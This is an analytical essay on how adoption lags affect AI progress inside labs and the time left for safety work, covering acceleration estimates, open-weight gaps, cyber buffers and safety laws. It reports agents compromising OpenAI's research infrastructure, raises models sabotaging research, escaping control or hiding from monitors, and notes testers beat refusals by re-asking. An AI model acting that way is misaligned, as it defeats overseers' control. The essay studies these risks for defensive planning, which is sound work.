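This estimate comes from successful practices, so it leaves out the possibility that nobody adopts the system. It also starts at the trial, so it omits any delay before someone runs one.

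Medical lags are a poor guide to uses of AI that need no permission, such as a doctor's question to a chatbot or a firm's order for a translation. They also don't predict how fast AI's abilities will grow, because a drug does not improve while doctors decide whether to prescribe it. The nearest medical parallel to a product that improves as it spreads is probably the GLP-1 drugs. Doctors rarely prescribed exenatide in its first ten years, and a forecast based on its uptake would have missed the success of semaglutide. Extrapolating from hospitals' use of today's AI could lead to the same mistake.

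Adoption lags also vary within a single hospital. British hospitals changed how they treated COVID-19 almost as soon as the RECOVERY trial's result on steroids came out, though many of them would have taken years to change routine care. A pandemic, a war or a severe staff shortage could similarly speed up the adoption of an AI system, whether or not there was good evidence that it worked.

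## Do adoption lags slow AI development inside the laboratories?

Adoption lags inside AI companies seem to last only months. Staff start using a new model in their own research soon after it exists, often before outsiders can buy it, and at Anthropic this has probably helped double the pace of progress. Limited computing power and the parts of research that AI still does badly slow progress more than adoption lags do.

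An AI company can use its own models in its own work, which researchers call internal deployment, without a regulator's licence, an insurer's approval or a customer's signature. The engineer who chooses the model usually benefits from it too. If internal deployment is fast, hospitals and governments could take decades to adopt AI without delaying the development of more capable systems. In Davidson's model, slow deployment could stretch takeoff from about five years towards twelve, so the speed of internal deployment matters.

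Code output at Anthropic suggests that staff adopt new models within months. According to METR researcher Kwa (2026), the code merged per contributor per day was 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Staff had Claude Mythos Preview in the first quarter, and outsiders first got it in April.

OpenAI's researchers changed their habits about as quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year but by mid-August used them daily, consuming more than $600 worth a day at customer prices.

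### What three companies measured

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), they divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had Anthropic's own models rate how far AI had automated it. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

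Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 26% figure, because the company published only totals. The figure could be too high if the models overrate their own work. It could be too low if the weights follow current staff time, since staff spend less time on whatever Claude takes over. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their slower scenarios once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Claude got about halfway to that threshold in six months, if "led" and "substantially automated" mean roughly the same thing.

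OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for inference (running a trained model to answer requests).

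In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Leaving them out probably inflates the success rate if they failed more often than the rest. But researchers also give agents harder work as they improve, so the success rate can understate their progress. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

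By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. It credited the above-trend score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

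Yet in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if that help had only just begun to matter. The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, while his comes from an interview. It also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without getting much faster.

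### An outside look at Anthropic

The best independent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

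The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

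METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. Its safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and its public report in August said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*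 (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July.

### Weak links

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 80 days of that work instantly. The other 20 days remain, so the project is at most five times faster. If AI does its share ten times faster instead of instantly, the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. Economists call this the weak-link argument, and it resembles Cowen's point about slow sectors of the economy. If ten of the remaining 20 days are spent waiting for a training run to finish, extra staff or agents won't shorten that wait.

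The limit is less strict if more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. A researcher who has no time to work out which of ten ideas is best could have agents test all ten. Tadepalli's model includes this possibility. With unlimited AI labour, research capacity can rise by at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. At σ = 0 there is no substitution, and the formula gives the fivefold limit above. Tadepalli's baseline is σ = 0.61, which he takes from Epoch AI's *GATE* model.

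| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up, no substitution | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |

The last column depends heavily on an assumption that comes from models of whole economies, not laboratories. AI labour is also limited, and in the same model research capacity can't exceed the sum of human and AI labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of human work, total output could be at most 4.1 times the human output, whatever share of tasks the agents could do.

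Kwa argues that Anthropic's code output is evidence against the strict version of the weak-link argument. If coding were half of a researcher's job and the other half were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no reason to more than double their code, but they produced eight times as much. Under a standard production function, in which output is the code multiplier raised to the power of coding's share of working time, researchers would be getting 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as much done, even with help only on code.

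This depends on the extra code being worth writing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as it used to be, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. He also describes colleagues generating code that they would never have written by hand, such as code that redid all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. His central guess is 2.5. If much of the new code is nearly worthless, though, the strict bottleneck could remain.

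### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the speed of progress is the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55 times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make progress only 1.77 times as fast, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

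Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a higher labour speed-up. Progress comes from both better algorithms and bigger training runs, so if algorithms alone account for a doubling of the overall pace, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Labour is only about half of what goes into better algorithms, so she squares that figure and gets a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate for today to perhaps ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve.

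Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up needed for a doubling at around five, and criticises an Anthropic estimate that seems to imply about 40. The range from 3.5 to 40 mostly reflects how little anyone knows about how much experiments matter.

Staff surveys don't settle whether adoption lags slow AI development inside the laboratories. In METR's May survey (2026), technical workers said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times but their speed by 3 times. METR (2026) had also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In February, METR (2026) reported that randomised trials had become difficult because so many developers refused to work without AI.

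### Could the loop sustain itself?

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips or staff. In his model, AI would have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep them from becoming the bottleneck. The compute needed to run AI would also have to fall quickly enough for a fixed stock of chips to cover the growing number of tasks.

He expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed one. For cost, he divides the growth of AI's efficiency by the growth of research staff, which gives 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 (both are logarithmic growth rates per year). Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain that the next doubling requires. The ratio for taking over tasks is 3.45, well above one.

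The inputs are uncertain, so he drew 200,000 combinations from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The result depends mostly on efficiency growth. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's ratio of 3.45 looks too high compared with Anthropic's own measurements. He inferred it from METR's time horizons, using a method that implies each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do. At METR's latest rate, horizons doubled more than once between February and August 2026, yet Claude's share of the work reached only 26%. With Anthropic's figures, his formula gives a ratio of about 0.8, which fails the test.

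That is a rough check on one company over six months, and completing a task half the time is an easier standard than leading the work. Some of the gap could also be a real adoption lag, if Claude can already lead work that staff still lead.

The model also leaves out two important factors: the computing power needed for experiments, which would make sustained acceleration less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make it more likely. Tadepalli counts such judgement only as an efficiency gain on tasks AI already does.

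### Judgement and safety checks

AI has improved fastest on research tasks with a clear right answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which models reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that stopped real research sessions at difficult points and compared Claude's next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents wrote in August, and people set the research priorities. According to Globaia, METR found that the speed-up at Anthropic comes mainly from AI assisting researchers,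 and that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

That would explain how progress could double when Claude leads only a quarter of the work. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, automating 26% of the work raises output by at most 1.4 times, so for progress to double, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

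Companies can also slow themselves down. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the system it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This pause is the closest equivalent in the laboratories to a regulator's delay, and it was very short compared with delays in medicine.

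A second restriction slowed work on OpenAI's most capable model, but researchers shifted most of the affected computing power to other models. On 7 August OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure systems, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59.2%. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of that drop.

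### The revenue channel

Slow adoption outside the laboratories could still slow AI development inside them by reducing their revenue, but there is little sign of that so far. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, so revenue has been growing faster than the computing power it helps to pay for.

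Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, tripling computing power multiplies the pace of research by roughly 1.64 (3^0.45), and doubling it multiplies the pace by roughly 1.37. If weak sales cut yearly growth in computing power from a tripling to a doubling, research would be about 17% slower after one year than it would have been, and 42% slower after three. To make up the difference, AI would have to speed up researchers by an extra 39% every year.

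The full effect would be larger, because companies also use chips for bigger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, the doubling time he uses would lengthen from 131 days to about 285, even if software kept improving at the same rate. Time horizons would still double several times while a hospital chose and installed an AI system.

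Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not by itself stop AI development, because the laboratories' revenue can keep growing if software firms and other quick adopters keep buying. Investors also pay for chips before customers do. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and took in less than $4 billion in revenue. Because the laboratories depend on investors, slow adoption could hurt them suddenly if investors pulled out, as they do in the Centre for Future Generations' scenario.

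## How much time do adoption lags give for safety work?

Slow adoption gives people time to make AI safer only if it delays a harmful use of AI for longer than it delays the safeguard, and often the safeguard is delayed longer. A criminal can download a model and misuse it without anyone's permission, while the hospital or power company that needs protection has to get budgets and committee approval and train staff. In 2026, people had roughly three to seven months to deal with misuse of the newest models. There may be no time to deal with dangers that arise inside an AI company.

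### The margin

Count from the day a dangerous capability first exists, and let H be the time until its harmful use becomes common. Before then, people have to notice the danger, which takes a time N, devise a safeguard (D) and get it adopted (A). The margin is

M = H − (N + D + A)

If the margin is positive, the safeguard is in place before the harm is common. For example, if harmful use takes 24 months to become common, and it takes 3 months to notice the danger, 6 to devise a safeguard and 12 to adopt it, the margin is 3 months. The table shows how an extra year of delay changes the margin.

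| Where the extra year falls | H, in months | N + D + A, in months | Margin, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| On the harm only | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| On the safeguard only | 24 | 33 | −9 |
| On both | 36 | 33 | 3 |

People who expect slow adoption to give safety work more time are thinking of the 15-month case. It applies to a fault in an AI product that hospitals are slow to buy and that the maker can fix for everyone with one update. The case with a margin of −9 months applies when criminals attack hospitals that are slow to update their computers.

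The formula is crude because harm builds up gradually and a partly adopted safeguard still protects some people. The steps can also overlap, and D is zero if the safeguard already exists.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an AI capability first exists and when it becomes widely available. The first model to reach some level of ability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a couple of years later a gaming computer is often enough. She argues that a rule meant to stop everyone from getting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, would therefore have to cover more and more people, until it was both oppressive and ineffective. Toner would instead use the time to prepare power and water companies for attacks,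 screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more of this work alongside limits on what models can do.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay releasing downloadable models, which raises H. Researchers can also predict dangerous abilities, which reduces N.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to take decades, but they don't claim that the same delays protect anyone from misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisational adoption, and that restricting models gains a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, such as AI-assisted tests of the defences of schools and power grids. They cite the early internet, where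 better browsers, bug bounties and faster updates contained the damage from worms without limits on who could own a computer. They concede that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. Defences lagged behind attacks in those years, and society coped because the damage was bearable. That precedent is less reassuring for a harm such as an engineered pandemic.

### Do criminals adopt slowly too?

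Harmful uses of AI may spread slowly for some of the same reasons as useful ones. Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2* points out that a predicted wave of AI fraud and cyberattacks had largely not arrived. It suggests that AI did little that criminals couldn't already do by hand, and that people with the skill to redesign a workflow around AI can usually earn a legal living.

The best measurement comes from Dread, a large forum on the dark web. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched about 373,000 posts and comments from nine of its fraud communities for 32 AI-related terms and found them in only 0.3%. In the hacking section, the monthly number of mentions rose 79-fold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The terms first appeared in the section on exploiting banks 18 months after the release, and in the section on laundering money after 27 months.

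Those two lags rest on eight mentions, three about banks and five about laundering. The bank section would have had about 11 mentions at the rate of the general fraud sections, so the shortage is probably real, but the date of the first mention in such a small section depends partly on luck. Posts also show only what criminals choose to discuss, and a criminal with a profitable new method has good reason to keep quiet about it.

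Other evidence suggests that adoption was limited, though growing. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes an analysis of 160 forum threads in which criminals mostly tried to adopt mainstream chatbots or bypass their limits, and had very little success with chatbots custom-made for crime. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Those losses are about a twentieth of the $16.6 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024.

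The reason adoption is slow matters more than how long it takes. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, thinks old, unrepaired flaws still earn attackers enough money that they don't need to use AI to find new ones. He expects them to adopt AI quickly if it can do the whole job. Doctors were similarly slow to prescribe baricitinib for COVID-19 when dexamethasone already worked. If adoption is slow because the old methods are good enough, H is long only until they stop being good enough or the new method becomes much easier.

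### Measuring the buffer

The best available measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A company can monitor how people use its closed model, ban users and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

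The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. The best open-weight model at the time matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the network. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

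In its December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that Kimi performed about as well as a closed model from June and judged that the gap had broadly held.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of 4 months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months when it measures ability by time horizon.

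| What the gap measures | Months behind | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | 3 | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon | 4.4 | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 | July 2026 | AISI |
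| Cybersecurity | 6–7 | October 2026 | Lee and Barry |

AI companies often have a model for weeks or months before they sell it, as Raschka notes, so the buffer is longer than these figures, though only the company can use the extra time. Many people also can't run the largest open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year.

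### What defenders did with five months

The buffer for AI hacking in 2026 has unusually clear dates. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting those two weeks, the buffer lasted a little under five months if GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks it is (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

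Some defenders used the time well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April with early access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla writes its own software, employs security engineers and can send an update to every user, none of which is true of most hospitals.

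Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, formalises the difference. Giving defenders a model early helps only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If each event is equally likely to happen at any moment, the chance of success is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here 1/μ is the average time defenders need, 1/λ is the average time attackers need to find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start. Suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. The head start then works about 11% of the time, whether it lasts one year or indefinitely.

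If attackers have to wait for the open-weight release, so that λ is zero, and the head start is 6.5 months, an organisation that needs two months on average has a 96% chance of being ready, while one that needs two years has a 24% chance. With a three-month head start, the chances are 78% and 12%. Extending the head start does little for the slowest organisations unless it adds years, so helping them move faster is more useful.

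Commey also shows that holding back a model can delay defenders more than attackers. A well-funded attacker may steal a model, copy one by training on its outputs, or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains free software waits for the public release.

### Dangers inside the laboratory

Toner explicitly says that adaptation buffers don't address the risk of AI systems escaping human control. A buffer protects outsiders while a model is still inside the company, but the company's own staff use the model in their work before anyone else. If that model sabotages research or breaks out of its restrictions, H may be a few days.

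One reply is that AI companies can also adopt safeguards quickly, because few people have to agree. When OpenAI shut down its training system in July 2026, approval was quick, but the company acted only after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Inside a laboratory, noticing the problem is more likely to be the bottleneck than getting a fix approved.

Another reply is that researchers can develop safeguards on today's models for use on later ones, so that D is over before dangerous systems exist. This works if those systems resemble their predecessors and if enough time passes between the two for researchers to learn something. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, about a year separates the superhuman coder from superintelligence, which would allow one attempt at a safeguard that takes a year to design and test.

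### Unused ability and sudden release

Slow adoption may also create risk by building up an overhang, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. If use trails ability by two years, then at METR's latest doubling rate for time horizons, the best models can do tasks about 100 times as long as the ones people give them, or about 11 times as long at the older, slower rate. Anything that removed the obstacle to adoption would bring that unused ability into use quickly, and safeguards designed for the earlier level of use might fail.

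Several things could remove the obstacle. Toner mentions a new technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A fall in price could also remove it, as could an emergency like COVID-19, which sped up British hospitals' switch to steroids.

AI capabilities can also jump. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. A planner who relied on that trend would have been off by about the length of the whole buffer.

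The overhang argument is strongest for things that one person can do with a computer, such as fraud or hacking. In a hospital, much of AI's ability goes unused because somebody has to reorganise the work first, and a cheaper model won't change that. Defenders also have unused ability, as Mozilla's experience in April shows. Hurrying everyone into using AI would shrink the overhang, but it would also expose more people to undiscovered faults. The argument therefore supports early adoption by defenders more than early adoption by everyone.

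### Fewer warnings

Second Thoughts argues that slow adoption by criminals may not give safety work any useful extra time. People often expect to find and deal with dangerous uses of a closed model before open-weight models catch up. But if criminals take 18 months to try something and open-weight models catch up in six, the first crimes appear a year after the capability can no longer be withdrawn. Slow misuse then raises H and N together.

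Slow spread gives people more time to respond after the first cases appear. On a logistic curve with growth rate k, uptake takes ln 11 / k to go from 1% to 10%, or about 55% of the time it takes to go from 10% to 90%. If misuse takes 15 years to go from 10% to 90%, about eight years separate the first visible cases, at 1%, from common harm, at 10%. If it takes three years, the gap is about 20 months. The extra time helps only against harms that come in many small cases, because the first engineered pandemic would already be a disaster.

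Testing is the better answer because it doesn't require waiting for a crime. AISI's exercises can show soon after a model's release what it can do to a network, and some companies test how much their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. But AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly.

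### How long safety rules take

Safety measures also take time to adopt, and the lags for legal measures are much longer than the buffers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers share information about AI incidents and that a task force look into independent audits. Anthropic published the first company framework for managing the risks of its most capable models in September 2023. American states have since turned all three ideas into law.

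| Safeguard | Early proposal or first example | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | September 2023 | January 2026 (California) | 2.3 |
| Reports of serious incidents | April 2020 | January 2026 (California) | 5.7 |
| Yearly independent audits | April 2020 | 2028 (Illinois) | Nearly 8 |

As in medicine, the length of the lag depends on the starting date. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, only a year and a half after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The European Union took more than four years to get from the first draft of its AI Act, in April 2021, to the date its rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

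Part of the American delay was political. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly audits from January 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The state's later law, SB 53, requires incident reports within 15 days and published frameworks, but no audits. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

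These laws came quickly compared with smoking bans in Britain, which became widespread 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking. But even the quickest of the three safeguards took 28 months, about four times the longest estimate of the cybersecurity gap. Most of the delay came after people had noticed the problem and proposed a solution, so A was the largest term.

The rules also don't cover some of the models that matter for misuse. New York's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a smaller company could publish a capable open-weight model without having to meet them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risk don't yet cover open-source ones.

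### An emergency repair

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026) reports that word leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026).

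The fixes came quickly for the same reasons as the switch to dexamethasone. The danger was urgent, the remedy was familiar, and one small group could release it. Yet the fixes were released about eight weeks after Z.ai's weights were due, so the flaws stayed open for the whole buffer in software that runs most of the web.

People also have to install a fix after it is released. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so the release starts H for everyone who hasn't installed it. Turning a fix into a working attack used to require scarce expertise, which protected people who updated late. Anthropic reports that its models have largely removed that protection.

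Open-weight models can do this too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. For flaws like these, the margin is H minus A, and H may now be days. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026), but this helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

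Mass harm has still been rarer than many people feared. In early October Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. By the end of the month, after the PHP flaws and a wave of others, he largely stood by this but was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. An attacker needs more than a flaw and, to use one of the Firefox attacks, for instance, must get the victim to visit a particular website.

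### Safeguards that don't work

Some AI safety practices will prove useless, just as many established medical practices did when researchers tested them. Training models to refuse harmful requests may already have partly failed, since AISI found that the refusals of open-weight models barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes protections for open-weight models as immature overall, though removing dangerous topics from the training data looks more promising.

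Counting incidents after adoption would rarely reveal that a safeguard is useless. If eight developers adopted one and none reported a serious incident for a year, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would still be about 3/8 incidents per company-year, or one every 2.7 company-years. The safeguard may have prevented incidents, or there may have been none to prevent.

Tests before adoption can be far more informative. A company could plant 200 examples of misbehaviour in its agents' logs and count how many a monitoring system catches, or measure how long skilled attackers take to break a model with and without a safeguard. It could also give the safeguard to its teams in waves, as researchers did in one trial of AI scribes, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting.

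But planted cases may differ from real ones. Lidocaine suppressed abnormal heart rhythms without reducing deaths. Similarly, a monitor could catch every planted case but miss a model that hides its behaviour. So companies should keep testing after adoption, especially when they change the model being monitored.

Waiting for proof delays the benefits of safeguards that work. The condition for adopting a doubtful treatment before its trial also applies to safeguards. Suppose testing a safeguard takes one year, and repealing it if it proves bad takes another nine. If the yearly benefit of a good safeguard equals the yearly harm of a bad one, it needs a 91% chance of working to justify adopting it now. If the benefit is 20 times the harm, a one in three chance is enough. Cheap safeguards against severe harms therefore deserve early adoption, provided they don't make people less careful. A review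 date in the law would make a bad rule quicker to repeal, and one in hospital protocols might have ended the tight glucose targets.

### Advice for long lags and short ones

If harmful uses spread over years, the best investment is in getting known safeguards adopted, by paying for security staff in hospitals and water companies, replacing old computers and testing new rules before making them compulsory. Governments would then have time to legislate, learn from incidents and correct mistakes. Biological weapons may be one of these slower threats, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and develop practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can tighten control over those steps now, without restricting AI models.

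If harmful uses spread within months, a law proposed after the danger appears will arrive too late. Safeguards then have to be ready before a model's release, and the people in charge need to decide in advance what will make them act. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. They also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow, and that much of the preparation they describe might have to happen in a fraction of the time or not at all. If lags are short, it also makes sense to delay the release of open-weight models with dangerous abilities, even by only a few weeks, provided that defenders who can act in that time get early access.

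Measures that shorten N and A, such as automatic software updates, are the most useful because they help in both cases, and nobody knows which case applies to a new capability. Sarma and colleagues also suggest tying each kind of response to its own evidence. Retraining programmes can wait for signs in the job market, but security measures should be based on what models can do in tests, because by the time misuse shows up in crime statistics the model may already be on thousands of computers.
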